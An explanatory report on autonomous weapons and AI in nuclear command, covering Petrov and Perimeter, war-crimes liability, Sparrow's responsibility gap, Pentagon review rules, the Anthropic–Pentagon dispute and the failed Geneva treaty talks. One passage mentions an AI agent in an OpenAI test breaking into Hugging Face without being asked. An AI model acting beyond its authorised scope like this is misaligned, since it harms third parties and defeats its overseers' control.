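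However, an opponent may fear automatic defences as much as offensive weapons, because a country with very good defences could attack first and then stop the weakened retaliation. The opponent may respond by building more missiles to keep its own threat credible, or by planning to use them earlier. Automatic defence therefore probably stabilises a relationship best when it protects people from limited attacks but can't stop a full retaliation.

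### Petrov and the nuclear button

The strongest case for keeping a person involved is an incident on 26 September 1983. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty at a bunker near Moscow when a new satellite system indicated that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. The satellites had registered sunlight reflecting off high clouds as missile launches.

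Petrov had no authority to launch anything, so the common claim that he alone prevented a nuclear war overstates his role. His superiors might also have doubted a warning that ground radar did not confirm. But if he had confirmed the alarm, they would have had only minutes to decide, at an especially tense time in the Cold War.

Some of Petrov's reasoning would be easy to automate. A program could wait for radar to confirm a satellite warning. His other main reason was that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, which required some understanding of what an attacker would want. Johnson, a researcher on nuclear weapons and AI, argues that replacing human critical thinking, empathy and intuition in strategic decisions would be "fundamentally destabilizing". Petrov's decision supports this, but it is only one case, and he later said he had been about 50% sure. In another case,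 the crew of the Vincennes wrongly overrode a machine.

Nuclear systems have to avoid such errors for decades. An automatic launch system with a 1% chance each year of launching on a false alarm would have about a 40% chance of doing so at least once in 50 years.

The Soviet Union nevertheless built a partly automatic system, called Perimeter or Dead Hand. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes how the system watched for a nuclear attack on Soviet territory and, if it could not reach the leadership, automatically passed the authority to launch to a lower-ranking officer. On this account, a person still made the final decision, so Perimeter was not fully autonomous. It may even have reduced the pressure to act quickly, because leaders who were sure of retaliation did not have to launch on the first warning. A Russian general said in 2011 that Perimeter was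 still in service, but how much of it is automatic today is not publicly known.

Some American writers want a system of this kind for the United States. Schwartz and Horowitz are more worried about a country using one to coerce others. A threat to start a nuclear war is normally hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. Automation makes the threat more believable by taking away the leader's chance to call off the attack. Schwartz and Horowitz tested this on British members of parliament and the general public with a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia and threatens NATO countries with a nuclear attack if they intervene. Respondents found the threat more credible when Russia had automated it, and were more willing to back down.

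People answering a survey might behave differently in a real crisis, but the result helps explain why a government might be tempted to automate its threats. It also shows a trade-off that better software can't fully remove. Because nobody can stop an automated threat from being carried out, the threat is credible, but a false alarm is deadly. A cyber dead hand would involve the same trade-off, with less destructive weapons.

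Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have made some commitment to human control of nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. The exceptions are Israel and North Korea. The United States promised in 2022 to keep a human in the loop, and in November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping both affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In June 2026, *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp) still treated China's commitment as a valuable first step, and reported that AI in nuclear operations was a low priority for the Pentagon compared with other uses.

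These commitments appear to stand, but they are political statements that a later government could drop, and outsiders cannot check whether a country is keeping them. Related arms control treaties are also weakening. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) reports that New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. It also suggests that nuclear-armed states may find it easier to cooperate on AI than on other nuclear issues.

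A promise about the decision to launch also doesn't cover what happens after launch. Russia's Status-6 is a nuclear-armed underwater drone designed to cross an ocean and attack the US coast. According to another RAND paper, it needs some autonomy because communicating under water is difficult, and it travels at perhaps 100 kilometres an hour. At that speed, a 7,000-kilometre voyage would take almost three days. Leaders can't recall a ballistic missile either, but it arrives in about half an hour. Two governments could agree to a ceasefire while the drone was still at sea and have no reliable way to recall it.

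The promise also doesn't cover what happens before the decision. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) explains that early-warning systems are already partly automated, and that AI could change how they process, verify and present information. A president could then make the launch decision personally, as promised, but base it on a summary written by software. *AI and Nuclear Command* (Arms Control Association, 2026) argues that states need to turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. One such safeguard would be to give the officers on duty the original radar and satellite data through a separate channel, so they could check a warning before passing it on.

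## Who answers for what an autonomous system does?

It is clear who is responsible when a president orders a nuclear launch, but less clear when an autonomous drone hits a bus, because the officer who launched the drone may not have known the bus existed. Lawyers then have to ask whether the attack broke the law of war and whether any person, company or state must answer for it. The answers can differ, because an army can break the law of war without any of its members committing a crime.

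### What a commander must settle before launch

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, places three main duties on people who plan or launch attacks. Distinction means aiming only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality means not attacking when they should expect civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. Precaution means doing everything feasible to check the target, limit civilian harm and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

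An officer who activates an autonomous weapon doesn't know exactly what it will hit, or when or where, so they can't apply each legal duty to a known target, as an officer aiming a missile at a building can. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) treats each engagement as an attack that begins when a person activates the weapon, because no one can judge the engagement after that. On this view, the officer must be satisfied at activation that every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, anywhere in the area and for as long as it is active. The ICRC acknowledges that lawyers disagree about when such an attack begins.

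On this reading, an officer can meet the duty of distinction in advance if the target's status is unlikely to change. A tank or military radar is almost always a lawful target and will still be one in an hour. But a hotel is a military objective only while it serves a military purpose, such as housing troops, and a utility truck may carry soldiers in the morning and fleeing families in the afternoon.

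A soldier who surrenders or collapses from a wound is no longer a lawful target, so a person's status can change within seconds. The ICRC notes that a soldier laying down a rifle may look to a sensor much like one raising it to fire. Even governments disagree about the white flag, which France and Belgium regard as surrender but the United States and Canada regard as a request to talk. In August the ICRC (2026) repeated its warning that autonomous weapons aimed at people could violate the ban on giving "no quarter", which means leaving no survivors.

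The law allows some doubt about a target. Schmitt (2013), a law professor who thinks existing law can handle these weapons, says an attacker must hold back when there is enough doubt to make a reasonable attacker hesitate. With a drone, whoever sets the confidence threshold makes that judgment in advance. In the earlier example of a busy road, 69% of the drone's strikes at the low threshold hit civilian vehicles. Launching it there would be an indiscriminate attack under the ICRC's reading of the law, and almost certainly under Schmitt's.

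Proportionality is harder to settle in advance, because the officer must weigh civilian harm against the value of a target nobody has found yet. Schmitt thinks software could estimate the harm about as well as the methods armed forces already use. To account for military advantage, he suggests that people set a conservative limit on civilian harm for each type of target, which the software could raise in some cases, such as when it found a group of tanks instead of one. But a tank firing on friendly troops is a much more valuable target than one parked far from the front, and a preset limit can reflect only the differences its programmers thought of. The ICRC proposes using these weapons only where there are no civilians, which makes the calculation easy but rules out most cities.

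The legal test of proportionality depends on what the attacker reasonably expected. In Schmitt's example, an attacker expects five civilian deaths and causes fifteen, and the attack was lawful if five deaths were not excessive. Test results therefore matter legally, because they help determine what an officer could reasonably expect.

The duty of precaution continues after launch, because it includes cancelling an attack if new facts show it to be unlawful. Nobody can cancel an attack by a drone that has no communication link. Launching such a drone isn't automatically illegal, since the law requires only feasible precautions. But the ICRC argues that choosing an autonomous weapon doesn't excuse skipping a precaution that another available weapon would have allowed. If a drone controlled through a fibre-optic cable could have done the same job, the law may require the officer to use it.

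### Sparrow's responsibility gap

Suppose the officer did all this properly and the machine still committed an atrocity. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It has not malfunctioned. It may have calculated, for example, that guarding prisoners would cost too much. Sparrow, a philosopher, argues as follows:

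1. An army may use a weapon only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers are not responsible for what a truly autonomous machine does.
3. Neither is the commander who sent it.
4. Neither is the machine.
5. It is therefore wrong to use such machines in war.

Sparrow defends the first premise by appealing to respect for the enemy. If nobody answers for killing enemies, we treat them "like vermin". Without someone to hold responsible, courts also couldn't punish war crimes, and armies would have less reason to avoid committing them. Sparrow accepts that accidents happen in any war, but objects to weapons for which it is typically impossible to find anyone responsible.

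The programmers are to blame if they were negligent. But if they warned the army that the machine might attack the wrong target, the responsibility passes to whoever used it anyway. A machine that learns from experience may do things its programmers could not predict or control, and blaming them for those things would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do.

Sparrow accepts that the commander is the natural person to blame when an existing weapon goes wrong, as when a shell lands in the wrong place. But if a machine really chooses its own targets for its own reasons, he argues, the commander no longer controls the choice and it becomes unfair to punish them for it. Sparrow compares these machines to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to fully control them but are too young to be blamed themselves.

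Sparrow argues that it makes sense to hold a machine responsible only if we could punish it, and that punishment requires suffering. If a court dismantled a drone, nobody would feel that justice had been done. If a machine could suffer in a way that mattered morally, losing it would be as bad as losing a soldier, and there would be little point in sending it in a soldier's place.

The argument doesn't apply to most of the weapons described so far. A cheap drone with fixed recognition software makes mistakes, but it has no reasons of its own, so Sparrow's comparison with artillery still holds. The argument is more relevant to agents built on language models, which can pursue a goal in ways their owners never considered.

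The third premise is the easiest to dispute, because people often answer for the risks they take with things they don't fully control. The owner of a dangerous dog is responsible for letting it loose, even though he doesn't decide whom it bites. In the same way, a commander can be guilty of launching a machine that might kill prisoners. Sparrow could reply that taking a risk is a lesser wrong than ordering a massacre. That seems right, so part of the gap remains. Someone may deserve blame, but less than the deaths would normally call for.

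### Who else could answer?

Schmitt replies that people always program the weapon and decide to use it. An operator commits a war crime by sending a weapon that can't distinguish civilians from combatants into an area where they mix, and so does any superior who orders it. This argument covers careless and malicious uses, but not a careful commander whose well-tested weapon does something nobody foresaw. Schmitt would presumably call that an accident. Whether such accidents are rare exceptions or the usual way these weapons fail depends on how the weapons perform.

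Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the chain of command can solve the problem because it already distributes responsibility for an army's actions. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a senior person could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do. That would at least make the person think hard before agreeing. But volunteering for punishment doesn't make someone guilty, so a court that convicted on that basis would be punishing a scapegoat.

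Under the doctrine of command responsibility, military commanders answer for crimes they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. This low standard makes it easier to hold commanders responsible, but the doctrine requires a crime by someone under their control. A drone can't commit a crime, so the doctrine applies only if a subordinate did, for example by programming a weapon to attack civilians.

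A state can owe compensation even when no individual is guilty. It is responsible for what its armed forces do, and claimants generally don't have to prove what any particular officer was thinking. In principle, this closes most of the legal gap for autonomous weapons, but international courts usually need the state's consent to hear a case. Compensation may also do little to deter a reckless officer, because taxpayers pay it.

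A manufacturer could be held liable for a defective weapon without proof of intent. However, US law protects military contractors that followed government-approved specifications and warned the government about known dangers. Companies that make parts are even further removed from liability. The Insider reports that in August 2026 Ukraine found the Nvidia module used in the Zaporizhzhia drones in a Russian cruise missile as well. Its markings showed it was made in March 2025, well after Western export restrictions began. If the module worked properly and reached Russia through resellers, a claimant would struggle to show that it was defective or that Nvidia had been careless.

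### What Article 30 requires

The International Criminal Court tries individuals for war crimes. Under Article 30 of its *Rome Statute*, a person is guilty only if they acted with "intent and knowledge", unless another rule sets a different standard. A person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or know that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events".

Recklessness means knowing about a serious risk and going ahead anyway. ICC judges ruled in the Jean-Pierre Bemba case in 2009 that recklessness does not satisfy Article 30, although an earlier decision had been more flexible.

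The earlier drone example shows where the line might fall. In the table, we assume that the drone's errors are independent and that the officer has seen accurate test results.

| Threshold | Civilian vehicles in the area | Chance of hitting at least one | What the officer knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1,000 | Almost 100% | It would happen |
| Low | 10 | 18% | There was a serious risk |
| High | 10 | 2% | There was a small risk |

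Only the officer in the first row clearly has the knowledge that Article 30 requires. Prosecutors would also need to show that the conduct fits a listed crime, such as launching an attack knowing that the civilian harm will be clearly excessive. The officer in the second row was arguably reckless and would probably escape conviction at the ICC.

If the second officer launches the same drone 30 times in similar conditions, the chance of hitting at least one civilian vehicle rises to 99.8%. The officer then knows that a civilian vehicle will be hit at some point, but not on which flight. Whether that knowledge is enough depends on whether judges treat the launches as one attack or thirty. The ICRC's view that every engagement is a separate attack was meant to protect civilians, but here it favours the defence.

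When the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted General Stanislav Galić over the shelling and sniping of Sarajevo, it held that wilfully attacking civilians includes attacking them recklessly, but that negligence is not enough. National courts may also apply a lower standard than the ICC.

Article 30 of the ICC's *Rome Statute* also gives officers a reason not to ask about error rates. Under Article 32, a mistake of fact is a defence if it means the person lacked the required intent or knowledge. An officer who honestly believed the road was empty may therefore be acquitted, even if a phone call would have shown otherwise. Judges can infer knowledge from the circumstances, and an army could make that inference much easier by requiring officers to sign a statement of the weapon's known error rates before each launch.

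### The Zaporizhzhia strike in court

If the most direct account of the July 2026 strike that killed three civilians is true, Russian operators chose the petrol station and the drone's software looked for propane tanks there. Ukraine joined the ICC in January 2025, so the court can try war crimes committed on Ukrainian territory even though Russia is not a member.

| Claim | Against | What to prove | Useful evidence |
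|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking a civilian object | The officer who chose the station, and any crew who knew | The station was civilian, and they knew this and meant to attack it | Orders, the mission file, records of who bought fuel there |
| Causing excessive civilian harm | The same officer | The expected harm was clearly excessive, and the officer knew it | Blast estimates, how many people were usually there |
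| Command responsibility | The unit's commander | Subordinates committed a crime that the commander knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish | Reports of earlier strikes, later orders |
| Compensation | Russia | Its forces unlawfully launched the drone, which caused the deaths | Wreckage, flight path |

The first charge looks strongest, and the drone's autonomy hardly affects it. Deliberately attacking a civilian object is a crime even if the attacker wants nobody to die and the drone misses, so prosecutors wouldn't have to prove that anyone intended the three deaths. Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks who intended them, given that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim", but on this account the operators chose one particular station, not just a category.

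The best defence would be that the station supplied fuel to Ukraine's army and was therefore a lawful target. Prosecutors would then have to rely on the second charge, which is harder to prove. That charge depends on the deaths the officer expected from propane tanks exploding in a city, not on the three deaths that occurred when the drone hit a wall.

*A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) emphasises the readable object-recognition code. In court, that code would show only what the makers wanted the weapon to attack, not who chose this station. The mission file and the orders matter more. Finding the officer responsible may require an intercepted message or a captured soldier, as with an ordinary missile strike.

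The case would be much weaker if the operators had chosen only an area and a type of object. Prosecutors would then have to show that the operators knew the drone would hit something civilian, and the defence could argue that nobody knew how an experimental weapon would behave. That argument becomes less believable with each launch. Russia had reportedly been testing these drones around the city since May, and Meduza describes them arriving in waves. A commander who had seen reports of the 6 July deaths and kept sending the same drones into the city could hardly claim not to know the risk.

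The programmers would be hard to convict because the ICC's rules on accomplices generally apply only to people who help in order to make the crime easier. Writing software that recognises fuel tanks would not be enough by itself.

### Could a machine behave better than a frightened soldier?

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, has argued since the 2000s that robots could eventually obey the law of war better than people do. He reasoned that a robot can wait for more certainty before firing because it doesn't need to protect itself, and that it lacks the human tendencies to seek revenge and to ignore evidence that contradicts expectations. Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", a program that would check each planned attack against coded rules and block unlawful ones. He also cited a US Army survey from 2006 in which about 10% of soldiers and marines in Iraq admitted to mistreating civilians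 or needlessly damaging their property.

In *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2025), a law professor, argues that a state should be allowed to use an autonomous weapon only in situations where it can prove that the weapon obeys the law at least as well as human soldiers. He thinks weapons could meet this standard fairly soon in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in close fighting in cities. He also argues that armies can train machines better than people in one respect, because no exercise can safely reproduce the fear of death that makes soldiers misjudge.

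Machines' lack of fear is a strong point in their favour, but fear isn't the only source of error. A machine that has learned to recognise a vehicle from the ground around it will still hit the wrong vehicle. Heller replies, correctly, that people are biased too and that training can't prepare them for everything, but soldiers can also refuse an order. If a commander sets the confidence threshold far too low, the machine will carry out the attacks, whereas at least some soldiers would object. Arkin's governor would help only if the same commander couldn't change its rules.

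The dignity objection holds that a person's death should follow from a decision by someone who understands what it means to kill, and that a machine can only match a person to a pattern. This objection would still apply if machines made fewer mistakes. Schwarz and Renic, quoted by Heller, object that machines "lack a conception of the value of life". Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, weighs the case for letting machines choose targets against an objection based on respect.

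Heller answers that it is ethically wrong to reject a weapon that would kill fewer civilians. Supporters can add that a soldier who fires a shell over a hill doesn't consider the individual victims either. The critics' best reply is that someone at least decided to attack that place at that time. This distinguishes a shell from a drone that searches a wide area for people to attack, but much less from a drone sent to one trench for five minutes.

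Evidence could settle much of the argument between Arkin and the technical critics. *Beyond the Ban* calls those who think machines can never comply "techno-pessimists", and tests could disprove their claim. Researchers could give machines and soldiers the same scenes and count wrongful shots, including those at people trying to surrender. Heller thinks surrender can mostly be recognised from visible behaviour, such as raised hands, whereas the ICRC thinks it depends too much on context. A test with ambiguous gestures would show who is closer to the truth, but testers would have no correct answer to score against where governments disagree about what a gesture means. Heller's critic Bo points out that good figures on human targeting errors are also scarce, so measuring the soldiers may be as hard as measuring the machines.

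Experiments can't show whether dignity matters more than saving lives, but they could show how many lives are at stake. Many people's answers would probably depend on whether that number was two or two thousand.

### When a civilian sets an agent running

Cyber agents also raise the question of who has taken part in an attack. IHL protects civilians from attack except while they take a direct part in hostilities. An enemy may therefore target a civilian who is firing a rifle but not one who works in a rifle factory. In *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law*, Saito, Godsoe and Phan (2026) ask whether a civilian who has set an AI agent to attack a military network is more like the shooter or the factory worker.

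They apply the ICRC's 2009 guidance, under which an act counts as direct participation only if it causes enough harm, causes it directly and is meant to help one side against the other. An act causes harm directly if the harm follows in "one causal step" or if the act is an integral part of a specific, coordinated operation. Planting a mine counts even though it may explode months later, but paying for the mine doesn't.

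Saito and colleagues compare three civilians. The first writes an attack program with a language model's help and then runs it. The second approves each step that an agent proposes. Both participate directly in hostilities, because a person makes the decisions that cause the harm. The third gives a group of agents a goal, such as breaking into the network of a Russian military supplier, and takes no further part. Over the following hours or days, the agents decide which flaws to exploit, and how and when to exploit them.

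On a strict reading, the third civilian does not participate directly, because the harm is many steps away and no other people are carrying out the operation. A mine also acts after its owner has left, but Saito and colleagues argue that the owner fixed in advance what would set it off, whereas the agents work out their own method. On this reading, the guidance groups the civilian with weapons researchers and financiers, even though the civilian started an attack on a chosen target. Saito and colleagues consider this result at odds with the rule's purpose.

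Saito and colleagues propose measuring how much the person specified at launch on a five-level scale. At level 1, the person sets out the target, the method and every step. At level 3, the person names a particular computer, and at level 4, a wider target such as a military installation. At level 5, the person states only an objective, and the agents also choose the targets. Saito and colleagues find that the law works well at levels 1 and 2, is still usable at levels 3 and 4, and breaks down at level 5.

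They place their third civilian at level 5, but this civilian named a particular supplier, which seems closer to level 4. A court could reasonably find that choosing an enemy target and launching an attack on it is direct participation, whatever method the agents then use. The ICRC's view that an attack with an autonomous weapon begins at activation supports that finding, although the ICRC was not writing about civilian hackers. Their argument is more convincing if the civilian asks only for damage to Russia's war effort and the agents choose the supplier.

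It is also unclear how long the civilian would remain a lawful target. If participation ends at launch, the enemy has only a few minutes to strike. If it continues for as long as the agents run, the enemy could lawfully bomb the civilian while they sleep. A broad reading could endanger many people, since the IT Army of Ukraine, a volunteer hacking group, gained about 300,000 subscribers within weeks in 2022. Under a narrow reading, countries can still prosecute hackers under ordinary computer-crime laws.

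Companies that host agents could log how much each user specified, which would give investigators evidence they now lack. Saito and colleagues acknowledge that this wouldn't cover people who run agents on their own computers.

Armed forces that use cyber agents have the same three duties as when they use drones, but only if the operation legally counts as an attack. Schmitt writes that malware likely to spread into civilian networks could be indiscriminate, but that a cyber operation must cause injury or physical damage to count as an attack. On that view, the rules on attacks might not apply to an agent that deletes a city's tax records. CADE's *ICRC calls for stronger application of international humanitarian law to cyber operations* (2026) reports that in July the ICRC urged states to reach a clearer shared understanding of the law, including the protection of civilian data.

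Outside war, the break-in at Hugging Face went further than any of the five levels, because OpenAI's staff had not asked for an attack on any real company. Criminal hacking laws usually require someone to intend the unauthorised access, and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI did. A negligence claim would be more promising, and would depend largely on whether the company took reasonable care when it built the test environment and after its monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June.

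## What rules have governments agreed?

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The most detailed public rules are probably the Pentagon's, which it wrote for itself and can change. In November 2026 the main diplomatic forum for these weapons agreed only to spend two more years drafting a text that may not be legally binding.

### How the Pentagon approves a weapon

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires most autonomous weapons to pass two senior reviews. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a weapon both before formal development starts and before troops may use it. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve it at the first review, and the under secretary for acquisition must do so at the second.

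Suppose a company proposes a drone that searches for military trucks. At the first review, the officials look at the design and plans and check whether the drone would stay within the area and time its commander intends, whether its targeting rules account for bystanders, and whether lawyers have done a preliminary review. At the second review, they look at evidence, including test results under realistic conditions and proof that engineers can reprogram the drone quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. A developer can't avoid this review by calling the drone a prototype, because the directive counts prototypes in operational use as fielded.

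The main weapons exempt from both reviews are semi-autonomous weapons, and supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed ships and vehicles, or deployed drones against sudden or massed attacks. The exemption for supervised weapons covers only those that fire at equipment, so a supervised gun that selected people as targets would need both reviews. US policy therefore already treats machines that target people as a more serious matter.

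A weapon also needs new reviews if its algorithms, targets or surroundings change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them. Switching the drone's targets from trucks to soldiers would clearly require new reviews. Retraining it to recognise the same trucks under snow might not, although the directive would still require tests. Whether a change needs new reviews therefore depends heavily on how broadly officials worded the first approval.

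The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need. The directive doesn't define "urgent" or limit how long a waiver lasts. Even with a waiver, the military must still test the weapon, have lawyers review it and design it for human judgment. Supporters can reasonably say that soldiers might die from a new kind of attack while three officials complete their reviews. But urgent needs arise mostly in war, when developers have had the least time for testing, so the waiver removes the senior reviews when they would be most useful.

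The reviews also depend on people to carry them out. The directive requires AI in weapons to follow the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, reports that the office meant to oversee responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. Officials also told the auditors who found this that AI projects don't always follow the guidelines closely, according to Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. The projects the auditors examined included target recognition.

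Cyber agents need none of these reviews, because the directive excludes cyberspace capabilities.

### The revision ordered in June 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and then review it every year. On 24 July Just Security still described the update as pending, and no revised text appears to be public as of early December. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or updated the directive without publishing the new version. A 2023 law requires it to notify the defence committees in Congress within 30 days of changing the directive, so some legislators may know more than the public.

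It is therefore unknown what the revision will change. The memorandum's general policy suggests a faster process, since it calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI. But it also requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable, and keeps commanders accountable for legal protections at every level. An official could cite the memorandum to support either looser or stricter reviews.

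The most ambitious outside proposal would extend the definition of an autonomous weapon beyond drones and missiles to the software that commands them. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the directive's test is about what selects and engages targets, and that a program that assigns targets to a hundred drones can meet it even if no single drone does. Its proposed definition covers any agent, in a munition or a command system, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

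This would close a loophole, because a company could otherwise move target selection from the drone to a server and argue that the drone only executes commands. But CSIS also describes a much wider scope: any military agent whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction. That could include a program that decides which unit gets ammunition first. A reviewer could review a few dozen targeting programs, but probably not every piece of planning software in the armed forces.

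### The dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in February 2026 was about whether a supplier may set its own limits on how its product is used. The Pentagon wanted permission to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the best current models were not reliable enough for such weapons, and offered to work with the Pentagon on research to improve their reliability. Pentagon officials replied that they did not want to use Claude for either purpose, but that a company should not decide how the military carries out lawful operations. When Anthropic kept to its terms, the administration told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

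If both sides meant what they said, Claude would not have controlled a fully autonomous weapon in February under either side's terms. Anthropic's terms would have required the Pentagon to ask Anthropic before changing that later, while the Pentagon's "all lawful purposes" terms would have allowed the change once a weapon had passed its reviews or received a waiver, because US law and policy don't ban these weapons.

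The Pentagon's best argument is that voters can remove a government but not a company's chief executive, and that soldiers can't rely on a tool its maker might withdraw. CSIS argues similarly that targeting software should be publicly owned, and compares it to the nuclear arsenal. Anthropic's best argument is that the maker knows most about how its model fails. Refusing a use before signing a contract is also very different from switching a system off during a battle, because the military can still buy elsewhere.

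The June memorandum addresses the second situation by requiring contracts or other means to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or block an AI system that troops depend on. It also orders agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, though this requirement can be waived for up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), reads this as an order to drop AI companies that want to limit government use of their products.

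That reading is plausible, though the memorandum never explicitly mentions limits on use. A contract term that forbids a use could count as a power to "prevent use", and so could training a model to refuse some requests. In the second case, even a company that signed without conditions might have to retrain its model.

### A command for drones

While the directive's revision was due, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth unveiled a plan on 30 September for an Autonomous Warfare Command (Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command would make heavy use of whatever the directive permits. It would bring the armed forces' scattered drone programmes under one four-star commander and combine buying drones with using them. An internal memo of 30 November sets a deadline of 7 January for proposing the first commander to the president and a target of 1 October 2027 for the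 command to begin operating (Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A new unified command needs legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't act.

The command's name is stronger evidence of ambition than of full autonomy, since its approved mission refers to "unmanned capabilities" and most of today's uncrewed drones have a remote pilot. Funding is a better indication of scale. CSIS reports that the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group started in late 2025 with $225 million, and that the request for fiscal year 2027 was about $54 billion, 240 times as much.

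Hegseth wants soldiers and engineers to work together to adapt drones quickly, as Ukraine does. That will strain the review process. If a unit changes its recognition software every week, officials must either approve a wide range of future versions in advance or decide each week whether the latest version differs too much from the one they approved. The directive binds every combatant command, so the new command would have to follow it too, unless the revision changes that.

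### Ban some, restrict the rest

Outside the United States, most of the diplomacy has taken place under the CCW, the UN convention on conventional weapons, which has 128 member states and separate protocols for particular weapons, such as mines. Experts have discussed autonomous weapons there for more than a decade, and the most widely supported idea is a "two-tier" agreement.

The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* describes two tiers of rules. The first would prohibit unpredictable weapons and weapons that target people directly. The second would allow other autonomous weapons but restrict their types of target, the area and time in which they operate, the situations in which armies use them, and the scale of use.

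The tiers would sort the weapons from earlier sections roughly as follows.

| Weapon | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Missile homing on a target a person chose | Outside both tiers | A person selected the target |
| Phalanx in automatic mode | Restricted | It fires at missiles and aircraft close to the ship |
| Harpy | Restricted | It attacks radars, but nine hours of searching may be too long |
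| Drone searching for trucks on a busy road | Restricted, and probably barred there | Too many civilian vehicles are nearby |
| Quadcopters sent to kill anyone they see | Banned | They target people |
| Weapon that keeps learning after launch | Banned | Nobody can predict what it will do |

The hardest line to draw is between targeting people and targeting objects, because a tank has a crew and a drone that attacks trucks will kill drivers. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, wants to prohibit weapons that target people "whether by design or in practice". A broad reading of "in practice" could ban many anti-vehicle weapons, while a narrow reading would cover only cases where an army labels a weapon "anti-vehicle" but uses it against infantry.

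The ban on unpredictable weapons would also need a threshold. Negotiators could require an army to show in tests that its weapon's error rate stays below a set limit under stated conditions. But few states could run the thousands of tests needed to show that failures are rare, and none would be keen to share the results.

### The night in Geneva

CCW members met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 to decide whether to start negotiating such an agreement. In October, a group of 50 states led by Ireland had called for a strict mandate. Under their plan, experts would negotiate for 25 days in 2027 and report a draft protocol that year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which summarises Guardian reporting.

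The CCW decides by consensus, so any one state can block a decision. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the main text shrank:

1. Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028.
2. By Thursday evening, "consider and formulate" stood in brackets as an alternative to "negotiate".
3. On Friday, delegates discussed a "framework protocol" that would mainly codify existing law. Hardly anyone seemed to know what that was.
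4. During the night, the protocol became "an instrument" with both binding and non-binding elements.
5. At about two in the morning, the text still provided for negotiating an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions".
6. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

Løvold, who works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, blames both Russia and the United States. The diplomats quoted by the Guardian accused Russia of deliberately stalling until time ran out, but said the American delegates were looking for a text everyone could accept (Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026)). CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) names Israel as a third opponent of stronger terms.

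Under the final decision, an expert group has 2027 and 2028 to draft the instrument. According to the legal news service Jurist, states will then decide whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

The governments' positions are less tidy than the headlines about a majority and a few blockers.

| Government or group | Position | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Voluntary norms first | It raised human control in talks with China the same week |
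| Russia | Existing law is enough, so no negotiations | Its delegates reportedly had no instructions to accept any |
| China | Support for a new protocol, or willingness to accept one | It has defined the weapons to ban very narrowly |
| Ukraine | Support or willingness | It is testing weapons that select their own targets |
| France and Germany | Signed the October call for a mandate | The Guardian later listed them among states preferring a non-binding text |
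| Britain | Did not sign the October call and prefers a non-binding text | NATO allies such as Belgium wanted a treaty |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Panama | A binding protocol, negotiated within a year | They had no way round the consensus rule |

The French and German positions may have changed during the week, or the two governments may have wanted formal negotiations without committing to a binding result. The published accounts don't show which explanation is correct.

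China's support for a ban is also narrower than it seems. In a 2018 paper, China described the weapons it would ban as lethal, fully autonomous, impossible to stop, indiscriminate, and able to learn beyond what people expect. If a weapon must meet all five conditions, a treaty on those terms would ban hardly any existing weapons, and China could sign it and keep everything it is building.

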